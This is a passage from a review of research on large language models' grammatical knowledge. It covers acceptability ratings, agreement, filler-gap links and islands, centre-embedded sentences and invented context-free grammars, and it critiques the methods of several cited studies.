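Linguists' examples are often unusual, and models may have been trained on published articles that contain some of them. Other researchers therefore introduce errors into ordinary text by translating it into another language and back with a weak translation program. For example, after translation into Chinese and back, "This essential motion cannot take place except in a liquid medium" became "The necessary motion in addition to the liquid medium does not occur".

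*Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) reports a separate experiment on 2,469 sentences of this kind with existing human judgments. GPT-3.5's answers correlated with people's at 0.83 when the choice was "natural" or "unnatural", 0.84 on a four-point scale, and 0.81 on a 100-point scale with a smaller set of sentences. The form of the question hardly mattered here, probably because the sentences range from fluent to garbled and because averaging 50 yes-or-no answers gives a graded score. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did much worse. On the four-point scale, it rated almost everything "somewhat natural", and its correlation with people fell to 0.49.

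These correlations have risen. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, gives 0.53 for the best neural network in 2017, 0.70 to 0.74 for models in 2020, and 0.89 for GPT-4o in 2026. The figures come from different sentences, and the earlier ones use scores that researchers calculated from the models' probabilities, while the last uses ratings that GPT-4o gave when asked.

The 0.89 comes from *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts* (Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues, 2026). In the same paper, probability scores from five small open models correlated with human ratings at 0.70 to 0.79, only a little above the 2020 figures. Much of the recent improvement may therefore be in how models answer when asked about acceptability.

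Jang and colleagues had people and seven models rate 300 sentences on a scale of 1 to 4. The sentences came from 75 originals, mostly from 2025, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some raters first saw a picture that matched the sentence, some saw an unrelated picture, and some saw none. The pictures made almost no difference to people's ratings. The damaged sentences averaged 1.96 without a picture, 2.02 after a matching one and 1.94 after an unrelated one.

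Pictures did change the models' ratings. After a picture, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-7B rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower, while a third model, InternVL3-8B, did the opposite. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) reports that people's ratings do move towards the middle of the scale after they read a text. Jang and colleagues suggest that people find a picture easier to ignore than a text, whereas a model processes the picture along with the words. They did not test the same sentences after a text, though, so the comparison between pictures and texts relies on two separate experiments.

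Context also changes models' judgments. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that models became better at minimal pairs as more grammatical sentences of a similar kind came before each pair. *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* (2026) reports that cues about where a sentence would be used shift the ratings of several newer models, but the size of the shift varies between models and subject areas.

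A model's ratings can differ greatly from people's even when the correlation is 0.89. Jang and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings. If people rate three sentences 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and a model rates them 1, 1.1 and 4, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4o's ratings clustered at the ends of the scale and InternVL3-8B's around 2 and 3, yet without pictures their correlations with people's ratings were almost the same (0.89 and 0.88).

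### When a model's answers and probabilities disagree

Researchers can check whether an open model's probabilities agree with its answers to questions. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 base and post-trained models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair, then asked about the sentences in eight different wordings. Some wordings asked for a choice between the two sentences and others for a judgment of one sentence alone. For the choices, they averaged the results over both orders of the sentences to cancel any preference for the one that came first.

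Both methods were accurate, but they often made errors on different pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them if their errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to about 86.5%.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested on the probabilities they assigned to sentences, while larger models did better when asked directly. Hu and colleagues had argued in their letter that asking models questions underestimates their linguistic knowledge. On this evidence, that is mainly true of small models.

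Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. The answers contained real information about grammar, but they did not match the model's own probabilities any better, so there was no sign that this information came from the probabilities the model uses to write. The team notes that larger commercial models might behave differently.

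Linguists trust acceptability judgments because they assume that a person's judgments and speech come from the same knowledge. That assumption is risky for a model, so its answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?", whether right or wrong, is weak evidence of how it writes.

Researchers who only want the most accurate judgment can combine methods. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compares nine methods on eight models. The best single method for English was to ask a yes-or-no question about each sentence in a pair and compare the probabilities of the answers. A model's bias towards "yes" affects both sentences, so much of it should cancel out. Combining this method with the probability of each sentence inside a suitable template was even more accurate.

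### Drawing the structure of a sentence

Linguists also explain why a sentence means what it does, often with a syntactic tree, a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. "Eliza wanted her cast out" has two trees. If "her cast" is a phrase, the sentence is about something like a plaster cast. If "cast out" is a phrase, Eliza wants someone to expel a woman.

In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023, later revised to include newer models) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 to write code that draws such trees. OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in 2024. The researchers wrote 30 new sentences for each task so that the models could not copy a published analysis, and three linguistics graduate students marked the results by majority vote.

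| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each reading of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a tree for a sentence in which a phrase contains another of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a tree that marks where a moved word belongs, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" | 93% | 20–27% |

The team also asked the models whether each sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous, and all four did very well. This means little, because every sentence was ambiguous and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

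In another task, each model got 40 words from an invented language and had to find a pronunciation rule, for example that consonants like "f" and "s" double between vowels. o1 identified where the rule applies in 63% of the languages, and the other models did so in fewer than 14%. The languages were new, so o1 must have worked out the rules from the words.

Beguš and colleagues speculate that o1 did better because it works through intermediate steps before answering, but o1 also differs from the other models in its training. Running one model with and without the intermediate steps would be a better test. The study did not test people on the tasks. Most native speakers have never learned to draw a syntactic tree, so the right comparison would be with trained linguists.

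Results on explicit analysis are still patchy. In their 2026 review, Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe a 2024 experiment in which models had to choose between a learner's sentence and its correction. The models' choices depended heavily on whether the question was in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian or Korean. Schneider and Anastasopoulos also note that nobody has yet tested the strongest current models on a collection of learners' questions about English grammar.

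Beguš and colleagues hope that the trees a model draws can reveal whether it uses sentence structure when it produces language. A correct tree is not enough to establish that, because textbooks and articles are full of trees and a model may have learned to draw them as a separate skill, as a student can learn to analyse a language without speaking it. Song and colleagues found that models' answers about grammar did not reliably follow the probabilities the same models use to write, which makes this a real possibility.

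## Syntactic structure: agreement, long-distance links and islands

Researchers can test whether a model uses sentence structure by giving it sentences in which a rule based on structure and a rule based on word order require different words. The model's choice of word is evidence of which kind of rule it follows.

One such sentence is "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". Sentences are hierarchical, with smaller phrases inside larger ones. "The cabinet" is part of the phrase "to the cabinet", which is part of the subject, "the keys to the cabinet". An English verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, here "keys", however many words come between them. A much simpler rule would be to agree with the nearest noun before the verb. Both rules give "annoy" in "The cats annoy Tim", but the simpler one gives "is" in the sentence about keys. The two rules give different verbs only when a noun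 that differs in number from the main noun comes between it and the verb. Researchers call this noun an attractor.

### Agreement since 2016

In 2016, Tal Linzen and two colleagues tested neural networks on subject-verb agreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the verb from singular to plural or the reverse. Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. They concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn the rule, and that the networks needed direct training on agreement.

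By 2019, an LSTM trained only to predict the next word scored 80% on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement pairs. GPT-2 scored 89%, close to the 91% that individual people scored. GPT-2 is a transformer, a model in which each word can draw directly on every earlier word, and most later language models are transformers too. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, published up to July 2025, and found a median BLiMP score above 85% for every kind of agreement.

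### Gaps and islands

In "What did she buy _?", "what" is the object of "buy" but comes at the front of the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) gives "The author, the teacher liked _" as another construction with a filler and a gap. The link between them can cross several clauses, as in "What did he say that she thought I bought _?", so a reader has to remember "what" until reaching the gap.

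Some parts of a sentence block the link. John Robert Ross described them in 1967, and linguists call them islands:

| Where the gap is | Example |
|---|---|
| In a clause attached to a noun | What did she hear the rumour that he bought _? |
| In an embedded question | What did she wonder who bought _? |
| In a clause that gives a reason | What did she leave because he bought _? |
| In one half of a pair joined by "and" | What does she hate art and love _? |

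The meanings are easy enough to work out (she left because he bought something, and the speaker wants to know what it was), but the questions sound wrong. The link in the acceptable question about what "I bought" is at least as long as the link in any of these, so distance is not the cause.

To measure whether a model links a filler to a gap, researchers use a method that Ethan Wilcox and colleagues introduced in 2018. They give the model the beginning of a sentence, once with "what" and once with "that", and record the surprisal of two possible next words. A full stop leaves a gap, while "it" fills the place where the gap would be. With invented numbers:

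| Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal of "it" | Surprisal of a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 9 | 2 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 3 | 8 |
| Difference | +6 | −6 |

The wh-licensing score is the first difference minus the second:

[S(it | what) − S(it | that)] − [S(stop | what) − S(stop | that)] = 6 − (−6) = 12

A high score means that "what" makes the model expect a gap and "that" makes it expect an object. In "I know what she drank whiskey and played", the gap would be in an island. If "it" has a surprisal of 7 after "what" and 3 after "that", and the full stop has a surprisal of 7.5 after "what" and 8 after "that", the score is (7 − 3) − (7.5 − 8) = 4.5.

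Taking differences removes the effects of individual words. For example, "played" can end a sentence more easily than "saw" because it often appears without an object. If this lowers the surprisal of the full stop by 3 in both the "what" and "that" versions, the score doesn't change.

### BLiMP by phenomenon

Warstadt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with individual people and with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words. The rows below are in order of GPT-2's performance relative to people, best first.

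| Phenomenon | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Ellipsis | 36.9% | 86.6% | 85.0% |
| Agreement of "this" or "these" with a noun | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Control and raising ("bound to", "unable to") | 68.5% | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| Filler-gap links | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
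| Binding | 64.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative polarity items ("ever") | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Which verbs take which objects | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | 79.5% | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Islands | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |

GPT-2 matched or exceeded human performance in three categories and fell furthest below it on islands and quantifiers. One quantifier pair contrasts the acceptable "No boy knew fewer than six guys" with the unacceptable "No boy knew at most six guys".

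Later models did better. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, the best model matched or beat individual people in seven of the eleven categories they compared. But median scores were below 75% for islands, quantifiers, negative polarity items, binding, control and raising, and verbs with their objects. Graichen and colleagues conclude that models are better at purely formal rules than at rules that also depend on meaning. Models that did well in one category also tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general ability rather than separate tricks.

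These medians are a poor guide to the best current models, because many of the scores come from small or old ones. *Explain-then-Process* (Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, by asking which sentence in a pair was more acceptable. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on many of the 67 sets, so the team kept only 20 on which it scored 90% or less. They then repeated the test, adding a short explanation of the relevant rule, written by the reasoning model o1, and an instruction to reason step by step.

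| Hardest BLiMP sets | GPT-4o, asked directly | GPT-4o, with rule and reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked directly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | 73.3% | 97.0% | 75.7% | 99.3% |
| Quantifiers | 81.0% | 100% | 62.3% | 100% |
| Filler-gap links | 75.3% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 97.8% |
| Islands | 77.2% | 81.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |

Negative polarity items show what the explanation adds. "Ever" needs something like "not" or "only" in the right structural position:

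- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

Both sentences contain "only" before "ever", but in the second, "only" is inside the clause about Danielle, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Without the rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the second as clearer. With the rule, it identified the position of "only" and chose correctly.

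The rule helped much less with islands. In one pair, the model had to identify "the patients' cleaning those banks" as a single phrase in "Who had the patients' cleaning those banks upset", which asks who was upset by the cleaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified only "the patients' cleaning" as the phrase and then applied the rule to the wrong words. The sentence is very awkward, and people also do worse on islands than on most of BLiMP.

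For models of 2024, the gaps in negative polarity items and quantifiers were mostly failures to apply a rule that the models could use once they were given it. The gap in islands was harder to close. Newer models reason better and may well have closed it, but these results don't show whether they have. The scores for negative polarity items also cover less than they seem to, because all 7,000 of BLiMP's pairs for these items use the word "ever", as *BLiMPPI* (2026) points out. The same paper cites a 2023 finding that models learn items that occur only in negative contexts better than "any", which occurs in a wider range of contexts.

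### Islands that are only partly closed

Many speakers accept "I know what he looked down and saw", even though "what" is the object of only one of the two verbs joined by "and". They reject "I know what he hates art and loves", which has the same structure, so the strength of the island must depend on the words. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested whether models' judgments vary with the words in the same way.

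Boguraev and Mahowald started with 46 phrases that 442 people had rated from 1 to 7 in an earlier study, with about twenty ratings for each phrase, and used the 33 that suited their test. They generated 400 minimal pairs for each phrase and calculated the average wh-licensing score in 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlation between these scores and the human ratings was 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

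This is evidence of human-like behaviour, because a model that treated all such phrases as equally bad would show no correlation with the ratings. But even a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The test sentences also differed, since people rated direct questions and the models read sentences that began with phrases like "I know what".

Boguraev and Mahowald then looked for the mechanism in three small models, including GPT-2. They began with ordinary sentences without "and":

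- I saw what she got. (A full stop comes next.)
- I saw that she got the … (An object comes next.)

They searched a model's hidden states for a single direction that encodes this difference. To test a direction, they ran the model on one sentence, replaced the hidden state's component along that direction with the one from the other sentence, and checked whether the predicted next word changed to match the other sentence. As a control, they trained the same procedure on swapped labels to see how much of the effect training alone could produce.

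The directions that controlled ordinary gaps also worked in the sentences with "and", and they worked better when the model linked "what" to the gap more strongly. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that models use one gap-filling mechanism for both kinds of sentence and that islands block it to varying degrees.

They also searched for the block itself by comparing phrases like "looked down and saw" with phrases like "baked cookies and won". Changing the hidden state along the directions they found made a model treat a bad phrase as a good one, even for phrases not used in the search. In a large body of unrelated text, the same directions separated an "and" that relates two events from an "and" that only lists things. The pair suggest that English speakers may make the same distinction, which psychologists could test.

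This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because altering the hidden states changed the models' predictions. But the study covers only one kind of island, in models with at most half a billion parameters.

### Questions and exceptions to islands

English forms a yes-or-no question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "is", to the front. "The boy who is crying will go outside" becomes "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" A rule that moved the first auxiliary in the sentence would instead give the ungrammatical "Is the boy who crying will go outside?"

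Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, tested questions like these, along with two exceptions to islands, in English and Norwegian. GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 rated 80 sets of sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Johnsen compared each rating with the 5 or 1 that linguists would expect.

GPT-4 was right on all the English questions, but it may not have needed to know which auxiliary should move. The ungrammatical example that Johnsen gives, "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?", adds a third auxiliary instead of moving one of the two, so a model could reject it for having too many verbs. For Norwegian, the paper reports 78% exact matches in one place and 100% accuracy in another.

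A gap inside an island can become acceptable if there is another gap outside it:

- Which organization did you donate money to _ because you believed in _?

The gap after "believed in" is in a reason clause, which would normally block it. Linguists call it a parasitic gap because it depends on the gap after "money to". Filling the gap after "money to" with "it" makes the sentence ungrammatical. GPT-4's ratings of the English examples were almost perfect. Johnsen's answer key has a flaw here too. Johnsen lists the version ending in "believed in it" as ungrammatical when describing the method, but treats it as well formed in the results, as most speakers surely would.

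The other exception involves clauses joined by "and". A gap in only one clause is usually bad, but "Which book did John read _ and Mary review _?" is fine because both clauses have one. GPT-4 matched the expected rating on 83% of the English items and 29% of the Norwegian ones, where its ratings were off by two points on average. Johnsen suggests that matching gaps in both clauses may be harder for models to capture than a chain of links.

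*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models sensitive to many islands, but that a 2024 study found them insensitive to both exceptions. Johnsen's results for parasitic gaps are more favourable. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from the method, since ratings and probabilities often disagree.

### Whether success means structure

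A model can get a minimal pair right without using hierarchical structure. The 5-gram model predicts each word from only the four before it and doesn't represent phrases, yet it scored 79.5% on irregular forms and 71.9% on verbs and their objects, so success in those categories is weak evidence of structure. Short word sequences can't explain GPT-2's 99.6% on reflexive pronouns, because the 5-gram model scored at chance there. But a model could still get "Many girls insulted themselves" right by matching the pronoun to the only noun before it.

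BLiMP's templates add to the doubt, because a model might respond to something that all the sentences in a set share. Newer collections depend less on templates. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), for Romanian, uses about ten hand-written pairs for each construction, and MultiBLiMP, which covers 101 languages, takes its agreement pairs from annotated text.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined the hidden states of seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one number in a layer's hidden state. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they found the 1% of units that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

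When the team split each set in half and searched the halves separately, 63% to 95% of the units found were the same, depending on the set. To test whether the sentences' shared wording caused this overlap, they repeated the search using only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap fell to about 1%, so shared wording alone can't explain the earlier result. Units found with BLiMP also overlapped significantly with those found using other collections of agreement and filler-gap sentences.

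Different kinds of agreement also shared units. Subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and "this" or "these" with a noun had 15% to 23% of their units in common, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena, and about 1% expected by chance. The overlap was therefore greater than chance, though most of the units were not shared. The team found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. The sets on quantifiers had few units in common even with one another.

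To test whether the units matter, the team set them to zero. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma. In some models, other units evidently do most of the processing or can compensate when these are disabled.

We would expect to find shared agreement units in a model with something like a general notion of agreement, but they don't show that the model finds the right noun by building a syntax tree. Li and Kim found an even broader signal, since a probe built on one BLiMP phenomenon usually worked on others too. The probe may be detecting only that something is wrong with the sentence, whatever the error is.

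Other researchers train a probe to reconstruct a sentence's syntactic tree, meaning the links between words such as a verb and its subject, from a model's hidden states. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, did this for 32 models and found no reliable relation between the accuracy of the trees and scores across BLiMP as a whole. If models relied on these trees, those whose trees the probe reconstructed more accurately should score higher. In the hardest agreement and filler-gap sets, whether the probe found the crucial link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

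The probes may be part of the problem. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that they favour links between neighbouring words. Their accuracy fell by 40 percentage points when three words separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The probes still recovered links far better than the raw hidden states did, and the predictability of the words made little difference, so they detect more than familiar word combinations. But they are worst at long links, where a rule about structure and a rule about word order differ most. A poor tree from a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has no structure. Experiments that change a model's internal state provide better evidence, but according to Graichen and colleagues, only 19% of the research on models' inner workings has used such methods.

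## Recursion: nested sentences and limits of depth

In "the keys to the cabinet", the phrase "the cabinet" can expand to "the cabinet in the hall" and then to "the cabinet in the hall of the house". Each longer phrase is of the same type as the one inside it. This is recursion, the repeated application of an operation to its own output. The operation can always be applied again, so a finite set of rules allows infinitely many sentences.

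The kind of recursion that people find hardest is centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another:

| Depth | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The dog ran. |
| 1 | The dog the cat chased ran. |
| 2 | The dog the cat the mouse feared chased ran. |
| 3 | The dog the cat the mouse the boy saw feared chased ran. |

Each row adds a relative clause to the last noun of the row above, and the depth is the number of these clauses. The verbs come in the opposite order to their subjects. At depth 3, the subject-verb pairs are "the boy saw", "the mouse feared", "the cat chased" and "the dog ran", so a reader has to remember "the dog" until the last word. "The boy saw the mouse that feared the cat that chased the dog that ran" describes the same events with the same number of relative clauses, but each verb comes soon after its subject and the sentence is easy to follow.

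### Why people get lost

Most people can follow a sentence nested to depth 1 but get lost at depth 2, where three nouns come before their three verbs. Most linguists, including Chomsky, attribute this to limits on memory, though English grammar might instead forbid more than one level of nesting. The memory explanation goes back to Victor Yngve in 1960.

Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, summarise the case that memory limits nesting. People easily reject "John ate apple the", which breaks a grammatical rule, whereas nested sentences slow readers down and cause mistakes. The difficulty grows with each level of nesting and shrinks if the innermost subject is a pronoun, as in "The dog the cat I own chased ran". A grammatical rule against nesting would not explain these effects.

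People also overlook a missing verb. Removing "chased" from the sentence at depth 2 gives "The dog the cat the mouse feared ran", which has three nouns but only two verbs. Lyn Frazier described this illusion in 1985, and Gibson and Thomas found in 1999 that people rate such sentences as highly as the complete ones. According to *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026), the best current explanation is that readers remember the beginning imperfectly and replace it with something similar that would make the sentence grammatical.

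Deep nesting is also rare. Fred Karlsson found in 2007 that written texts seldom go beyond depth 2 and that speech has almost no multiple nesting. A model therefore sees very few deeply nested sentences in training, so they are a good test of whether it has learned a general rule.

### Agreement inside nested clauses

In 2021, Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that LSTMs did worse than guessing on some verbs inside nested clauses, while people did better than guessing. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test with eight transformers. These were four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa (a model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it), and two models trained on Italian. The English sentences came in two lengths:

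- The keys that the man holds are …
- The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are …

The team checked whether the models gave the singular or the plural form of each verb the higher probability. The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on "holds" in the short sentences. In the long ones, which add only three words, they fell below chance when the three nouns were plural, singular and plural. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to favour "hold" instead of "holds".

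A score below chance suggests that the models systematically preferred the wrong form. Here both of the other nouns were plural, and the models also made more errors on singular verbs in general. Distance can't fully explain the errors, because the models did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", which is further from its noun. The Italian models did badly even on the short sentences, probably because they had too little training. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing is more brittle in transformers than in people.

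Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. The people knew the purpose of the task, practised on 40 trials and received feedback after every answer. The models got only the beginning of a sentence. They had learned from internet text that contains many agreement errors, so without context an error might be a reasonable prediction.

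Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Some tests began with two or eight correct sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable", which shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences. Without these examples, the larger model did worse than chance in two of the hardest combinations of singular and plural. With two short examples, it made fewer errors than people in every combination, and with eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. The smaller model also outperformed people.

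The larger model kept most of this advantage on harder sentences. Its error rate stayed below 20% when two more plural phrases were added before the verb. It made more errors with another level of nesting, but still fewer than people made on the original sentences.

To check whether the model had learned the nested pattern from the examples in its prompt, Lampinen used eight examples without any nesting. The model still did much better than people. A search of the training data found none of the test sentences, and none with the structure of the deepest ones. The examples apparently served mainly to indicate that careful, grammatical sentences would follow.

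Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. The 55 participants did not clearly do better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences after their practice. They may have improved with repetition, but each saw the crucial sentence type only five times, too little data to be sure.

A comparison of abilities therefore has to give people and models similar help in understanding the task. Lampinen's version is fairer than the original, but the people read Italian and could report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to choose at the verb. The results refute the claim that transformers can't handle these sentences, but they are weaker evidence of how far the models surpass people.

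### Sentences in which mailmen seat waiters

A model can choose the right verb form if it finds the right noun, but understanding the sentence also requires knowing who did what. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) found that recurrent models, the family that includes LSTMs, already had some sensitivity to this in depth-1 sentences. They would assign a higher probability to "The letter that the child wrote arrived" than to "The letter that the child arrived wrote", where the verbs are in the wrong order.

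At greater depths, a model could ignore the structure and guess from the words. If a sentence contains a cat, a dog, "chased" and "meowed", the cat probably meowed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests for this with CenterBench, a benchmark of 360 sentences of depth 1 to 6, half of them plausible and half implausible. In the implausible ones, each noun has the next noun's typical actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

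Each noun has six questions, for 9,720 in all. The easy ones are about what someone did or who did something to them. Others are about how many people or things the sentence mentions, or what events led to an action. The team tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with direct answers and then with step-by-step reasoning. For DeepSeek, the reasoning test used a separate model, R1.

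When the models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. These are Claude's results on the easy questions:

| Depth | Plausible, direct | Implausible, direct | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
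| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Plausible and implausible sentences have the same structure, so a model that relied on structure alone should do equally well on both. Claude's direct answers clearly relied on plausibility from depth 3 onwards. Some of the gap between the two may instead come from strange uses of verbs in a few of the implausible sentences (in one, a lion "echolocated" a skunk).

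The other questions are less informative. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the answer key lists the startling as the event that led to the barking, but the sentence doesn't state a cause. Even at depth 1, Claude's direct answers to these hard questions were right only about half the time. The paper's headline figure for Claude is a median gap of 26.8 points between plausible and implausible sentences, but in its table the gap stays below 5 points on medium questions and below 9 on hard ones. These figures are hard to reconcile unless large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

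The human comparison was a pilot with 24 volunteers. It used one plausible and one implausible sentence at each depth from 1 to 4, and three people answered six questions about each sentence. On the plausible sentences, they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4. Madhusudan and colleagues infer that people process these sentences differently from models. But each percentage comes from only 18 answers, and the rise from 39% to 72% surely doesn't mean that people find depth 4 easier than depth 3.

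*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) made a larger comparison, testing people and many models on seven difficult structures, including sentences like "The boy that the cat the dog scared liked laughed". People averaged no more than 41.7% on any of the seven. Claude's 81.8% on implausible sentences at depth 2 is far above these human averages, though the questions were not the same.

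Madhusudan and colleagues report that GPT-4 stayed accurate down to three or four levels of nesting when asked who performed which action. Daniel Hardt's *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025) also tested depths 1 to 4. The models in his study were almost perfect when given examples first, but the study did not control for plausibility.

### Grammars invented for the test

English sentences always leave open the possibility that a model is using its knowledge of English words. To rule this out, researchers invent a grammar, include its rules in the prompt and test whether the model can apply them. They usually use a context-free grammar, in which each rule replaces one symbol with others, whatever surrounds it. Such grammars can describe nesting. Here is a small one, simplified from an example in Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*:

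- S → A B
- A → C A
- A → t23
- B → t4
- C → t30 or t24

The second rule is recursive, because A appears on both sides of the arrow. Starting from S, we can use that rule three times and produce the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4". The model must determine whether the grammar can produce a given string.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, along with strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested whether eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek could tell if a grammar generates a given string. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4%, GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, and the three small open models scored just under 50%. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all the models fell to around chance on the largest grammars.

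The standard way of checking a string takes time that grows with the cube of its length, so doubling the length means about eight times as much work. But the amount of text the models wrote before answering peaked early, at around 10% of the limit, and then fell as the strings got longer. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning was visible, went from trying to apply the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length.

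Li, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, tested ten models on small programming languages for controlling a robot. The programs contained loops and conditions nested up to ten deep, and meaningless strings like "v_xkqm" replaced familiar keywords. The models had to translate English instructions into these languages while reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best. Of its programs, 68.5% were valid and 39.5% also had exactly the right structure, compared with 38% and 10% for GPT-5.2.

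When Li and colleagues varied the nesting depth for one model, Mimo-V2-flash, the share of programs with the right structure fell from 39% at depth 2 to 0.5% at depth 20. They also conclude that models rely on familiar keywords, but their results hardly support this. At depth 10, ordinary keywords raised the same model's score only from 9% to 10.5%, or three more programs out of 200.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) went beyond context-free grammars. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them, and context-free languages are on its second level. Most of the 115 tasks were new, and they typically required a model to trace the steps of such a machine and get every part of the answer right. o3 scored highest of the twelve models, at 27.8%, and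 GPT-5 scored 20%.

Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls strictly from level to level, but GPT-5's did not. It scored 7% and 19% on the two groups of context-free tasks and about 21% on both of the higher levels. Flaws in the tasks may also partly explain the low scores. In the paper's example, the machine has two different instructions for the same state and symbol, and the solver must work out which one applies.

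None of these three benchmarks gives a human score. They test whether a model can apply a list of numbered rules, much as a student does in a logic exercise. English speakers never look up such a list to decide whether a sentence is English, so failure on these tests shows that the models apply explicit recursive rules unreliably, but it is little evidence of how well they know English.

### Excusing failure at depth

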